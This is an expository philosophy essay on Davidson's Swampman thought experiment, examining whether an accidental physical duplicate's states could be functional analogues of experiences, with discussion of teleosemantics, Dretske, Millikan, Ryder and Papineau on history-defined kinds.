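# Functional analogues of experiences: whether a duplicate's states can do the work of experiences without being experiences

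## Duplicates without a history, and theories that deny them experiences

According to some theories in the philosophy of mind, whether a creature has experiences depends partly on its history. An experience here is a mental state that there is something it is like to be in, such as a pain or a sensation of red; philosophers also call such states phenomenally conscious. On these theories, a brain state counts as a pain partly because of what happened long before it, when natural selection shaped the creature's ancestors or the creature itself learned something. This has a strange implication for a duplicate, a being physically identical to a person at a given moment, particle for particle. If a duplicate came about by accident, it would have no past, and so according to these theories it would have no experiences. It would feel nothing if it were burned, even though it would scream.

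Many people treat that consequence as a refutation. Some philosophers accept it, and one way to soften it, the analogue reply, is to add that the duplicate loses nothing by lacking experiences. On this view, its states are functional analogues of experiences, which currently play the same causal role without being experiences. The duplicate would likewise have organs that work like eyes without being eyes. To judge this reply, one has to know how anyone concludes that the duplicate lacks experiences.

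### Swampman and his forerunners

The standard example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, who is standing nearby, to his elements. By pure coincidence, the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on Davidson's subject, radical interpretation (how one could work out from scratch what a speaker means), and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

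Davidson nonetheless thought there was a difference. He argued that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the sound "house", because he did not learn it in circumstances that could give it a meaning. Davidson could not see how the replica could have any thoughts at all. On his view, in the basic cases, a thought is about the moon because sightings of the moon have caused the thinker to hold certain sentences true. Swampman has no such causal history, though he can acquire one. In a footnote that credits Stephen Stich with a very similar example, Davidson denies that an accidentally created object could never think, and says that Swampman "simply needs time".

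The same essay compares thoughts with sunburn. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but a person whose skin was in exactly the same condition from some other cause would not be sunburned. Davidson coined the word "sunnishburn" for the condition both people share. He used the comparison to show that a state can be wholly inside a person even though its classification depends on something outside. He applied this to thought and meaning, and drew no conclusion about whether Swampman could have a headache. The comparison leaves that question open, since pain might be defined partly by its cause, like sunburn, or by the condition alone, like sunnishburn.

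The idea of an accidental creature is older than Davidson's essay. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined the whole lion species coalescing into existence one day without having evolved. He argued against historical accounts of biological function on the grounds that these lions' hearts would surely still be for pumping blood. In 1984 Ruth Garrett Millikan imagined randomly moving molecules coming together by accident to form your exact physical double. She drew the opposite lesson, that the double has no ideas, beliefs, fears or hopes because its evolutionary history is wrong.

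In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan later compared her passage with Davidson's and noted that he was concerned with Swampman's lack of a personal past, while she was concerned mainly with his lack of an evolutionary one. The difference matters because Swampman would acquire a personal past by living for a few years, but he could never acquire ancestors. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports that for Millikan and Karen Neander, learning cannot begin without capacities shaped by evolution, so Swampman could never acquire more than replica-beliefs.

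### From hearts to sensations

A trait's selected function, also called its aetiological function, is the effect for which past selection favoured the trait, and which explains why the trait exists. The heart's selected function is to pump blood, because pumping helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but this is not a selected function because it gave them no such help. A state's causal role consists of what typically causes it now and what it causes in turn, regardless of its evolutionary history. For example, damage to the body typically causes pain, and pain makes people wince and protect the injured part.

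The two notions of function differ when something breaks. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. If a thing's functions are only its present dispositions, this kind of failure is impossible, because a gland cannot both have a disposition and lack it. In Lalor's example, a blood clot lodges in a man's coronary artery, and at that instant his accidental double materialises with the same kind of clot. Both grip their chests. On the historical view, something is wrong with the man but not with the double, because the double's "heart" isn't supposed to do anything.

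Teleosemantics applies this idea to the mind. It is the theory that what a mental state represents depends on functions, which in the standard version are selected functions. In an example from *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014), a state represents snakes if past selection favoured it for registering snakes and for triggering behaviour that helps when a snake is nearby.

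Teleosemantic theories appeal to the past mostly to make room for error. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in poor light and believes that there is a cat in front of her. If a belief were about whatever causes it, Joan's belief would be about cats-or-small-foxes, and she would be right. The same would go for any other apparent mistake. A teleosemanticist can say instead that the state has the function of occurring when there are cats, and that this time a fox triggered it. Past selection sets the standard by which the state is wrong, much as it sets the standard by which the clotted heart is failing.

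Strong representationalism connects this to feeling. It holds that the felt character of an experience is identical to representational content that meets certain further conditions. When you look at a ripe tomato, the redness you are aware of is, on this theory, just your visual system representing a surface as red in a way that meets those conditions. The conditions are needed because you can believe in a dark kitchen that tomatoes are red without having any sensation of red. Michael Tye, one of the theory's two best-known defenders, therefore requires the content to be nonconceptual and ready for further cognitive processing (Gray 2003, *Tye's Representationalism*).

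The other is Fred Dretske. In *Experience as Representation*, he holds that the felt character of an experience depends on the properties that the experience represents things as having, whether or not anything is there to have them, so a hallucinated tomato can look as red as a real one. His book *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) combines this view with a claim about functions. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, the book's central thesis is that everything mental is a matter of representation, and that representation in turn is entirely a matter of which states have the function of carrying information about what. If functions depend on history, this thesis leaves Swampman with very little mental life.

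### The denial, step by step

Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The felt character of an experience is identical to representational content of a certain sort (strong representationalism). A state with no content therefore has no felt character, and is not an experience.
2. A state has representational content only if it has a suitable function, such as the function of carrying information about the colour of a surface (teleosemantics).
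3. A state has such a function only if past selection favoured states of its type, or the mechanisms that produce them, for doing what the function consists in (the historical account of function).
4. At the moment he forms, Swampman has no history of selection, either through evolution or through learning.
5. So none of his states has a function of this kind; so none has content; so he has no experiences.

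The argument is valid and step 4 is true by stipulation, so its soundness depends on the first three steps. Philosophers have defended each of these for reasons unrelated to Swampman. Steps 2 to 4 alone imply only that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, and step 1 is needed to conclude that he also has no pains.

The words "at the moment he forms" also matter, because how long the denial lasts depends on what counts as selection. Lalor thinks very little is needed. His Swampman, a double of Lalor himself, appears just as Lalor is about to shoo away a fly, and an instant later both begin to wave a hand. If there is no fly near Swampman, he soon stops waving, but if there is one, his eyes follow it and he keeps waving. The fit between his inner states and the fly then helps cause those states to persist, and Lalor thinks this is enough to make them about the fly. Swampman therefore becomes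 a thinker almost at once. But even on this account, his states have no content in the first instant, before any contact with his surroundings, so step 1 would deny him a sensation of red for that instant too.

The conclusion conflicts with narrow supervenience, the thesis that beings alike in their present inner physical properties are alike in their experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers find this thesis plausible. If two brains are in the same state down to the last ion, it is hard to see how their experiences could differ. If Swampman duplicates Davidson's inner physical state at a moment when Davidson has a sensation of red, narrow supervenience implies that Swampman has one too, but step 5 implies that he has none.

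This contradiction comes from holding all three theories together, not from any single step of the derivation. Felt character then depends on the past because content does. Someone could identify felt character with content and keep narrow supervenience if content depended only on what lies inside the skin. Someone else could hold that content depends on selection and keep narrow supervenience for sensations by denying that sensations are a matter of content. In Davidson's terms, pain is like sunnishburn under narrow supervenience but like sunburn under the derivation.

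### Ways out

One response is to reject step 3 and define functions without reference to history. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) counts Boorse's account as one that does this. On his account, a trait's function is its current contribution to the organism's needs, purposes and goals. On Bence Nanay's more recent modal theory, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eye-like organs would help to keep him alive, so on this view they have functions, and his states can have contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nanay's theory has been heavily criticized. It also notes that Gualtiero Piccinini's rival account, which defines functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction, does not avoid history entirely, because what counts as "regular" depends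 on a population of organisms that may extend into the past.

On Tye's tracking theory, a state represents a property if, under optimal conditions, it occurs when and only when the property is present, and because it is present. For an evolved creature, optimal conditions are those in which its senses work as they evolved to. Swampman did not evolve, so Tye (1998), in *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism*, proposed that such a creature can track its surroundings when it functions well in them. A Swampman who finds the door and avoids the furniture would then see colours as Davidson did.

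Ned Block raised a difficulty for an earlier form of this mixed view, which let normal causes in the present environment fix the contents of Swampman's states. Block had invented Inverted Earth, a planet where everything has the opposite colour to the one it has here, so a traveller wearing colour-inverting lenses notices no change on arrival. According to a course handout by Jeff Speaks, *inverted earth* (2009), Block observed that Swampman could make the trip too. Once the new planet has become Swampman's normal environment, the normal causes of his states have changed and their contents should change with them, but everything looks the same to him as it always did.

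Removing history from a theory of experience does not guarantee narrow supervenience either. Gray describes Tye's example of two very simple, physically identical creatures, each with a single sense. On one planet, only one kind of energy ever reaches the creature's receptors, and Tye grants that it has experiences. On the other, several kinds do, so the creature tracks no single property, and Tye concludes that it has no experiences. Gray doubts this because our sense of heat responds to both contact with warm objects and radiation, which involve different kinds of energy, and we plainly feel warmth. Whether or not Gray is right, Tye's theory allows physical duplicates to differ in whether they feel anything, even when history plays no part in the difference.

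A second response rejects step 1 and separates experience from content. Swampman could then be in agony despite having no beliefs. Dan Ryder allows for this in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, writing that, on teleosemantics, Swampman may have no mental states "except perhaps phenomenal states". Neander and David Papineau have both defended the separation. It is awkward, though, because if Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content.

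Papineau has also argued that a theory of what representation is in the actual world need not worry about imaginary cases like Swampman, just as chemists do not worry about an invented liquid that behaves like water but is not H2O. Peters answers that evolution must have produced real cases, because the first animal to acquire a useful inner state by mutation had no history of selection for that state. Its offspring did have such a history, yet they behaved as their parent did. Peter Schulte objects that if it is even possible for Swampman to have contentful states without selection, teleosemantics has failed to say what content is. This objection seems right as far as reduction goes, and it gives a committed teleosemanticist reason to take the last option.

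That option is to accept the denial. Dretske accepts it for experiences, which commits him to rejecting narrow supervenience, while others accept it only for thoughts. Anyone who accepts it for experiences must still account for the Swampman who picks up a hot pan, drops it, swears and holds his hand under the cold tap. According to the analogue reply, he is in a state that has the causes and effects of pain and plays the same role for him that pain plays for us.

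## The comparison with eyes and humans

The man with the burnt hand has two organs in his face that focus light onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. If an organ needs the right selected function to be an eye, these are not eyes. He has no parents, so by a biologist's usual test he is not a human being either. He still finds the tap. Someone who accepts that Swampman has no experiences can therefore point to his "eyes" and ask why his "pain" should trouble us any more than they do. This is an argument by parity, one that asks us to treat like cases alike:

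1. Swampman's light-focusing organs are not eyes, because an organ is an eye only if it has the right selected function.
2. Swampman is not human, because a creature is human only if it descends from humans.
3. Neither fact makes any difference to how he gets on. The organs guide his movements, and he lives as a human does.
4. Experiences are kinds of the same sort: a state is an experience only if it has the right history.
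5. So Swampman loses no more by lacking experiences than he does by lacking eyes or by not being human.

We can check the third step for the organs, because we know what eyes are good for and can see that Swampman's organs do it. A lens bends light because of its shape, whatever its owner's ancestors were like. Nothing in the list shows that the same is true of pain. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, that the functional analogue does for Swampman whatever an experience does for the person who has it. How plausible that is depends on what one counts as the work of an experience. Whether eyes, humans and experiences are historical kinds is a separate dispute, and the argument would need the extra premise even if they all were.

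### Where the comparisons come from

Millikan holds that an organ that focused light in order to warm an animal's eggs would not be an eye, and that an organ that focused light "for no purpose at all" would have even less claim to be one. She holds the same about thinking, so in her view whatever goes on in Swampman's head is not thinking. Because he has no adaptations, his parts work properly or improperly only relative to what some observer wants from them, and if his brain would make a good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

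This does not reassure Millikan. In much of her article, she tries to show that the difference between Davidson and Swampman is more than a matter of words. She recalls William James's story about a camping party that circled a tree to see a squirrel, while the squirrel kept to the far side of the trunk with its belly towards them. They went around the squirrel in one sense of "around" but not in another, and once someone has separated the two senses, there is nothing left to find out. Millikan thinks that anyone who argues about Swampman has to show that the dispute about him is different.

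Her demand raises a problem for the parity argument. If asking whether Swampman has eyes is like asking the question about the squirrel, we can easily agree that he loses nothing by lacking them, since we have only declined to use a word. But hardly anyone thinks that whether his hand hurts is also a matter of word choice. So the more the question about eyes looks like a choice of vocabulary, the less we can learn from it about pain.

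The comparison with species comes mainly from Neander, who wrote about a "swampcow" in 1996. A swampcow is an exact copy of a cow, formed by accident, just as Swampman is an exact copy of Davidson. It is not a cow, because no cow gave birth to it. According to Millikan, Neander objected that philosophers should not meddle with the biologists' definition of a species, which clearly excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull had gone further, arguing that a species is less like a class of similar things than like one large, scattered individual that persists through time. On their view, an animal must be born of dogs to be a dog, however closely it resembles them.

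The third step is in the same spirit as saying that a farmer could milk a swampcow. But Neander had a different purpose in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and Millikan both maintained that the common intuition that Swampman has thoughts is false. Someone who took a swampcow for a cow would be making a similar mistake. This gives us a reason to distrust the feeling that Swampman must have thoughts, but no reason to think that he is as well off without them.

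*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes Dretske's example of a whirlwind that assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of his own Toyota Tercel. The fuel gauge in his car represents how much petrol is in the tank, but the gauge in the copy, Twin Tercel, represents nothing because it has no function of indicating anything. Dretske expects us to agree about the car, and then invites us to draw the same conclusion about Swampman.

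The example relies on a distinction between indicating something and representing it. McIntyre (1999) explains in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?* that, for Dretske, a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property, or providing information about it. A thermometer that stays below freezing for weeks may indicate that sweater sales are about to rise, but it doesn't represent sweater sales, because nobody made it for that. The needle in Twin Tercel indicates the petrol level because it rises and falls with the petrol, but it doesn't represent that level, because nobody made it for anything. Dretske applied the same reasoning to heads in *Naturalizing the Mind*. In a passage that McIntyre quotes, he wrote that two heads could be physically indistinguishable and yet "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not".

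Of the three comparisons, this one is the closest to the analogue reply. Dretske thinks the felt character of an experience consists in representation. Twin Tercel's gauge doesn't represent anything, yet a driver could rely on its needle just as well as on the original. The needle is useful to the driver, however, who looks at it and stops for petrol. If she kept the car for a year, it would be natural to say that the gauge had acquired a function. Swampman's states have no separate user, so if they are useful to anyone, they are useful to him. The comparison shows that a thing can guide behaviour without representing, but not that a feeling could be missing without loss to the one who would have had it, because nobody supposed that the gauge felt anything.

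Lalor adapts Shylock's speech in *The Merchant of Venice* to express the opposing intuition. Has Swampman not eyes, hands, organs, senses, passions? Do the same weapons not hurt him, and if you tickle him, does he not laugh? Shylock argues by parity, from shared reactions to a shared nature. A defender of the analogue reply has to say that, strictly speaking, Swampman has no eyes, which sounds like harmless pedantry. But he also has to say that, strictly speaking, weapons don't hurt Swampman, and that no longer sounds harmless.

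### How much each author denies

These authors don't all deny Swampman the same things. In *Monsters Among Us*, Schroeder sorts them by which monsters they accept as possible. The monsters include zombies, which are living beings physically just like people but without consciousness, and what he calls "swampfolk", who are apparently normal people with no beliefs or desires. Schroeder says that Millikan, Neander, Papineau and Kim Sterelny all allow that swampfolk are physically possible, and that Dretske and William Lycan allow that zombies are possible as well.

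Millikan's 1984 list of what an accidental double would lack does not include sensations, so one could accept the whole list and still think that the double's hand hurts.

Neander and Papineau, who separate experience from content, explicitly allow for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau even allowed, in 2001 and again in 2016, that the ordinary view that Swampman would have thoughts may well be true.

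Dan Ryder's *Teleosemantics and Swampman* takes a different position and develops an analogue reply for thoughts. Ryder thinks the brain builds working models of its surroundings. A model plays the role of a belief when incoming information sets it, and the role of a desire when the creature's needs set it and it steers movement. Swampman's states can play these causal roles, so Ryder concludes that Swampman has beliefs and desires, but that nothing determines what they are about. Davidson's brain acquired its model of his house from the house, whereas Swampman's matching structure arose by chance.

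An accidental match can still be useful. Ryder imagines a hiker who finds a rock that happens to have the same shape as Davidson's house and uses it to work out something he doesn't know about the house. The rock doesn't represent the house, but the hiker gets the right answer from it. Likewise, an observer could assign contents "by fiat" to Swampman's inner structures, based on what they fit and what he applies them to. She could then explain that he opened the door because he wanted to see his mother and expected her to be there, much as she would for Davidson.

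Ryder points out that the substitute has limits. Suppose that one of Swampman's structures fits elms and beeches equally badly. If the structure were Davidson's and elms had formed it, we could conclude that he had false beliefs about elms. But nothing settles which trees Swampman's structure is about, so there is no particular thing that he is wrong about. Even for thoughts, then, Swampman's analogues can explain why he succeeds, but they can't be false in the way that a belief can.

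Dretske denies that Swampman has thoughts or experiences. As Skokowski explains, on Dretske's theory experiences get their functions from the evolution of the species, and thoughts get theirs from what the individual learns. Learning is like painting numbers on the blank dial of a speedometer whose needle already moves with the speed of the car. On this view, the speedometer itself, which stands for experience, has to come from evolution, so Swampman would never have a sensation, however long he lived.

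Experience can still be physical on this view. The past is physical too, and two worlds with the same physical past and present would contain the same experiences. But the view makes experience depend on facts that no examination of the body could reveal. Tye's 1998 proposal, which lets Swampman have experiences, falls outside this group.

Most of these philosophers therefore don't need an analogue of pain, because if Swampman's hand really hurts, there is no need for a substitute. As a reply about experiences, the analogue reply is useful only to people who, like Dretske and Lycan, deny that Swampman has any.

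### Can anything look red to Swampman?

Many readers will want to agree with Neander and Papineau that Swampman has feelings but no thoughts. *Intentionality and Qualia* rejects that position but describes its appeal well: a difference in surroundings might change what one of two identical twins is thinking about, but it would hardly change how a tomato looks to him.

The difficulty is that looking red seems to be a matter of being represented as red. Suppose that Davidson and Swampman are both facing a white wall lit by a red lamp. The wall looks red to Davidson, and he is under an illusion, because it is white. On the middle position, Swampman's experience feels exactly the same. But none of his states has any content, so the wall can't match or fail to match them, and he can't be under an illusion. The wall looks red to him without seeming to him to be any way that a wall could be. This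 comes close to contradicting the claim that his experience feels the same as Davidson's.

Pains raise the same problem as colours. When someone burns their palm, they feel the pain in the palm. People who have lost a hand sometimes feel pain where the hand used to be, and it is natural to say that their experience misleads them about where something is wrong. If Swampman's pain feels as though it is in his palm, it too appears to be about a part of his body.

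A defender can answer that when a wall looks red to someone, there is normally both a felt quality and a representation of the wall as red, and that Swampman has only the felt quality. In place of the representation, he has dispositions to say "red", match the wall with tomatoes and act surprised when the lamp goes out. This is Ryder's content by fiat, applied to vision. The middle position therefore doesn't need an analogue of feeling, but it does need an analogue of content inside each experience.

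This is consistent, but it implies that strong representationalism is false. If Swampman can have the quality without the content, the quality is not identical to any content. Neander and Papineau can accept that conclusion, but a strong representationalist can't, and her view is the one that led to denying that Swampman has experiences in the first place.

Dretske argued against the underlying intuition in the last chapter of *Naturalizing the Mind*. As Skokowski summarises the argument, a person needs the concept of red to be aware that she is experiencing red. Other thought experiments about duplicates seem to show that concepts depend partly on things outside the head. Awareness of one's own experiences therefore depends on those things too, and Dretske concludes that the qualities of experience are no more in the head than meanings are.

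This argument doesn't show that Swampman lacks experiences. On Dretske's own account, someone can be aware of the colour red without having the concept of red, and two-year-olds are conscious before they can think of themselves as representing anything. A Swampman without concepts couldn't recognise his sensation as a sensation of red, but he might still have it. The argument better supports a doubt about his reports. If noticing one's experiences takes concepts that Swampman lacks, his insistence that his hand hurts isn't conclusive evidence of whether it does.

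### Four senses of "the same work"

Suppose Davidson and Swampman each pick up a hot pan in identical kitchens. If Dretske is right about them, Davidson is in pain and Swampman is in a functional analogue of pain. Whether the analogue does the same work as pain depends on which work we mean.

Swampman's state causes all the behaviour that pain causes. Both men open their hands, swear and run the cold tap. These movements have the same physical explanation in each case, down to the individual nerve cells, because the men's bodies and kitchens are identical. It is less clear that Swampman runs the tap *in order to* soothe his hand, since that would require an intention, and on Millikan's account such a double has none.

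Pain also supports scientific generalisations. A psychologist who has studied how some people react to burns can predict how others will. Millikan argues that no single empirical science could cover both Swampman and the rest of us. She defines a "real kind" as a group in which predictions from some members to others succeed for a good reason. Humans form a real kind because they copy their genes from a common pool and selection keeps removing harmful variants. Davidson and Swampman form another, with probably only two members, because they have the same inner constitution. But you and Swampman share no real kind narrower than *physical object*.

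Millikan accepts that if humans generally salivate, then Davidson probably does, and if Davidson does, then Swampman probably does too. But she argues that the connection between humans in general and Swampman is purely logical, because nothing about humans causes or explains anything about him. Studying him wouldn't help with the next creature to come out of the swamp either. One could imagine a series of possible accidental objects, each differing from the last by a molecule, that led from Swampman to the Eiffel Tower with no natural place to draw a line. Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, reports that many philosophers find this way of thinking about kinds conclusive against the Swampman objection, since kinds that rest on mere similarity don't serve the purposes of science.

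A doctor in the burns unit could ignore all this and treat Swampman like any other patient, and her predictions about his blisters would come true. But she couldn't explain why he has a reflex that pulls his hand away from heat. Davidson has the reflex because it saved his ancestors from injury, whereas the only explanation for Swampman's is the accident. So the analogue supports predictions about one individual without belonging to a kind that a science could study. The same is true of Swampman's eye-like organs, so the parity between eyes and experiences holds here, even though the analogues don't play quite the same role as the originals.

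A functional analogue can't, by definition, do the work of being felt, because a state that felt like pain would be an experience. Anyone who gives the analogue reply must therefore say either that being felt is no part of an experience's work or that its absence doesn't matter. The comparison with eyes supports neither claim, because an eye isn't a felt state. Feeling can also occur without the behaviour that usually accompanies it. A surgical patient given a paralysing drug and too little anaesthetic may feel a burn but be unable to move.

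Animal experiments have produced real cases in which an organ does something other than what it evolved to do. Schroeder describes how researchers redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets and hamsters to the parts of the brain that normally relay hearing or touch. The cortex that receives signals from those parts took on much of the organisation of visual cortex, and the animals behaved as though they could see, if not very well. In the ferret, however, natural selection had favoured that cortex for responding to sound. Schroeder argues that on an evolutionary theory of content it should still represent sounds. If felt character goes with content, the cortex would guide the ferret by light, as in seeing, while the ferret had experiences of hearing. Schroeder takes cases like this as a reason to doubt such theories, because this result is much harder to accept about an actual ferret than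 about a man made by lightning.

The remaining kind of work is moral. Davidson's pain gives other people a reason to help him, and it is unclear whether Swampman's state gives them one. The comparison with being human helps less than it first seems to. Not being human seems a small loss largely because we assume that Swampman still has feelings. Millikan, while making a different argument, imagines people discovering Swampman's origins, denying him human rights and locking him up for life in a perception laboratory at MIT. Most of us would think that his lack of human parents was no excuse. The obvious reason is that he could suffer there as much as anyone, but Dretske's view rules that reason out.

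An optician could fit the duplicate with glasses without deciding whether he has eyes. But a doctor with one dose of morphine and two screaming patients, the duplicate and an ordinary man, would have to care whether the duplicate is in pain, because if Dretske is right, only the ordinary man is suffering.

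## Whether experiences are a kind defined by history

The parity argument works only if a state's past decides whether it is an experience, as the argument's defenders think the past decides whether something is an eye or a human. Everyone agrees about what Swampman is made of and how he will behave, so the question of whether he has experiences may only be about how to use words, as with William James's squirrel. Millikan shows how such a question could arise when a man thinks about his wife. Four things normally go together: his ancestors evolved brains that can form thoughts, he formed this thought through his dealings with her, his neurons are connected in a certain way, and he tends to recognise her and to direct certain actions at her. Swampman has the connections and something like the tendencies but lacks the other two, and ordinary English usage doesn't settle whether two out of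 four are enough.

In the nineteenth century, some people resisted the idea of nonconscious thought because it sounded like a contradiction. Millikan thinks they were wrong to, since if something is like thought in every other way that matters to us, we should be free to call it thought. Someone could make the same argument for calling Swampman's states experiences. Millikan therefore has to find a difference between him and us that matters, and she looks for it in what scientists need from their categories.

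### Why Millikan leaves Swampman out

Her real kinds, whose members support reliable predictions about one another for a good reason, are her solution to a puzzle about species. David Hull believed that a species is a single scattered individual. If so, its name can't appear in a law of nature, and Hull concluded that there is no human nature. Hilary Putnam's account of natural kinds, the best known in philosophy, seems to lead to the same conclusion. Putnam defined a kind by an inner structure that produces its visible properties, as the structure of gold does. Humans share no such structure, since nearly every human gene comes in several versions. Human psychology would then have no kind to study.

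Millikan thinks this is plainly wrong, because students learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog. The lesson carries over to other frogs for the same reasons that make humans a real kind, and because the genes in a shared pool have to work together in almost any combination. Frogs are alike because of where they came from, whereas samples of gold are alike because of their composition. Both are real kinds, and chairs and 1969 Plymouth Valiants are real kinds in a rougher sense.

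This is why she won't count Swampman as one of us, even though we can safely predict, by way of Davidson, that he has a salivation reflex. Davidson shares one kind with other humans because of common ancestry and another with Swampman because of identical make-up, and the two kinds support different predictions. By examining Swampman, we could learn that Davidson is tall, speaks French with an accent and will play the piano if pressed, none of which we could learn by examining other people. So two things that each share a kind with a third needn't share a kind with each other. A man may look like his brother because they have the same parents, and like a stranger by chance. We could then guess the stranger's appearance from the brother's, even though the two aren't related.

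So Swampman isn't human, but it doesn't follow that his reflex differs in kind from ours. When Davidson smells lunch, signals travel from his nose to his brain and on to his salivary glands. A physiologist would give the same explanation for you and for Swampman, and it would be true of all three because of how their nerves and glands are connected. The three share a make-up, as samples of gold do, though much less exactly. Millikan objects that such a kind has no natural boundary. That may be true, but a kind that includes chairs has none either. She also argues that nothing empirical would follow from defining a kind by function alone, without an actual species to fix the hardware, but Swampman's hardware is the same as ours.

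Millikan says that belief, desire and thought are kinds formed in the same way as the kind *human*. Her point about salivation doesn't establish this for them or for pain, because any of these states could be like the salivation reflex, which a creature can have whatever its ancestry.

### The comparison with water

Teleosemanticists also defend the role of history by comparing representation with water. People knew water as the clear, tasteless liquid in rivers long before chemists discovered that it is H2O. In John Locke's terms, the familiar features are water's nominal essence, and its underlying nature is its real essence. Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that behaves like water but isn't H2O, so it has water's nominal essence without its real one. Likewise, Swampman might fit our everyday idea of a creature with beliefs but have states that lack the real essence of beliefs.

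Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) gave a more cautious version of this defence. It replied to David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who had imagined a patient who can no longer form certain beliefs because of brain damage. Surgeons plan to fit a silicon implant, but stray molecules in the laboratory form a perfect replica of it by chance, and the surgeons use the replica by mistake. The replica works, and it would be absurd for the patient to complain that it had no history of selection, so history doesn't seem to be what we care about in a belief.

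Papineau agreed that we don't care about the history. But a traveller dying of thirst wouldn't turn down a pool of XYZ either, and that doesn't undermine the chemists' claim, which is only that H2O fills the role of water in the actual world. On Papineau's account, teleosemanticists similarly claim that states with a history of selection fill the role of belief in the actual world, so imaginary exceptions don't count against teleosemantics. Scientists can also set aside a few actual exceptions, such as rare molecules of heavy water, but if swamp people were common, teleosemantics would be false.

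This left open whether Swampman has beliefs. He doesn't if "belief" always refers to the sort of state that fills the role in the actual world, even when we describe an imaginary situation, but he does if it refers to whatever would fill the role in the situation described. Papineau thought that the choice between these readings was a matter of English usage and that nothing in science depended on it.

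The defence may protect teleosemantics, but it can't support the analogue reply, which asserts that Swampman lacks experiences. If "pain" refers to whatever would fill the role of pain in the imagined swamp, Swampman has pain itself, not an analogue of it. Papineau separates experience from content and didn't apply the defence to experiences. He set strong representationalism aside in a note.

Because teleosemantics is a theory of what belief is, it can't ignore merely possible cases such as Swampman. Its defenders have to explain why a state that successfully guides behaviour must also have a history of selection to count as a belief. In 2002, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson made the related complaint that Papineau's version hardly differed from the view that a belief is whatever brain state plays the role we associate with belief.

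According to Papineau's *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), Peter Schulte objected in *Why Mental Content is not Like Water* (2020) that a property doesn't define a kind just because the two always occur together. Water is also the liquid that covers 71% of the earth, but being H2O is what makes it water, because that composition explains the features by which we recognise it. We recognise beliefs by what typically causes them, what they make people do and when the resulting actions succeed. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain these features, since they depend on how the brain is now. Swampman's states have the same causes and effects as Davidson's, so we should look for the explanation in something the two men share.

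The comparison with water is odd because XYZ's composition is what keeps it from being water, whereas Swampman is made of the right material.

Papineau had already conceded in 2001 that classifying a state by its history adds no property that causes anything now, but he argued that it could still help us predict behaviour. For example, you will understand the quirks of a machine used as a spinning wheel better if you know that it was built as a bicycle. But an accidental duplicate of the machine would have the same quirks, and knowing about bicycles would help you understand them just as much. The useful information is how the machine is built, and its history is one way of learning that.

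Schulte suggested that defenders of teleosemantics could say that our everyday concept of belief includes a standard that true beliefs meet and false ones don't, and that selection explains this standard. Papineau rejected this, arguing that selection can't explain why we really ought to believe what is true. Evolution may have designed our knuckles for hitting people, but that gives us no reason to hit anyone. If the standard is only a convention, like wearing a tie with a suit, a theory without history can supply one. And if the idea is that beliefs have a design, opponents who think Swampman has beliefs won't grant that having a design is part of the everyday concept.

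### What holds a kind together

Papineau's 2022 reply to Schulte starts with natural kinds in general. Members of a kind share many properties. All horses, for example, eat grass, grow manes and have uncloven hooves. When properties regularly occur together, either one causes another or they have a common cause. A horse's mane doesn't cause its hooves, so some further property of horses must account for the whole cluster. Papineau calls such a property "super-explanatory" and identifies it with the essence of the kind.

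On this account, a kind's essence explains why the same features keep occurring together across its members, but it needn't explain how any one member comes to have them. For water, the explanation is the composition of each sample. Copies of *Moby Dick* share their features because printers copied them all from one original, and Papineau follows Millikan in calling such groups historical kinds. Species are historical kinds too. The philosopher Michael Devitt has argued that a species' essence lies in its genes, since they explain how each tiger comes to have stripes and claws. Papineau replies that we would still need to know why the gene for one feature keeps occurring with the gene for another, and that common ancestry explains this.

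He also recognises functional kinds, whose members are alike because similar selective pressures shaped them separately. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, can swoop, and have large beaks or mouths, because anything that lives by catching insects in the air needs these features. They did not inherit them from one ancestral hunter.

Papineau argues that representation is a functional kind as well. In animals that represent their surroundings, one part of the system produces inner states and another part uses them to guide behaviour. The states vary with the circumstances, so a frog has different states for insects at different distances and in different directions. An animal can usually get into the right state from varied evidence, as when a monkey recognises a leopard from an odd angle or behind leaves. Processing often involves intermediate states, such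 as those representing edges, and conditioning refines the system. Systems with some of these features generally have the others. Papineau says that such systems evolved many times, and that eyes alone appeared independently in dozens of lineages. He concludes that the features occur together because of common selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances, not common ancestry. On this view, that selection is the essence of representation, and Schulte was wrong to insist that the essence must be something inside the animal.

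On this view Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent", which is firmer than anything Papineau said in 2001. Swampman's states have all the features on the list, but only by coincidence. Papineau allows for such coincidences in a footnote. If Jim and John's shirts generally match in colour, there is something to explain, but if they match on just one day, there isn't, and Swampman's case is like that single match.

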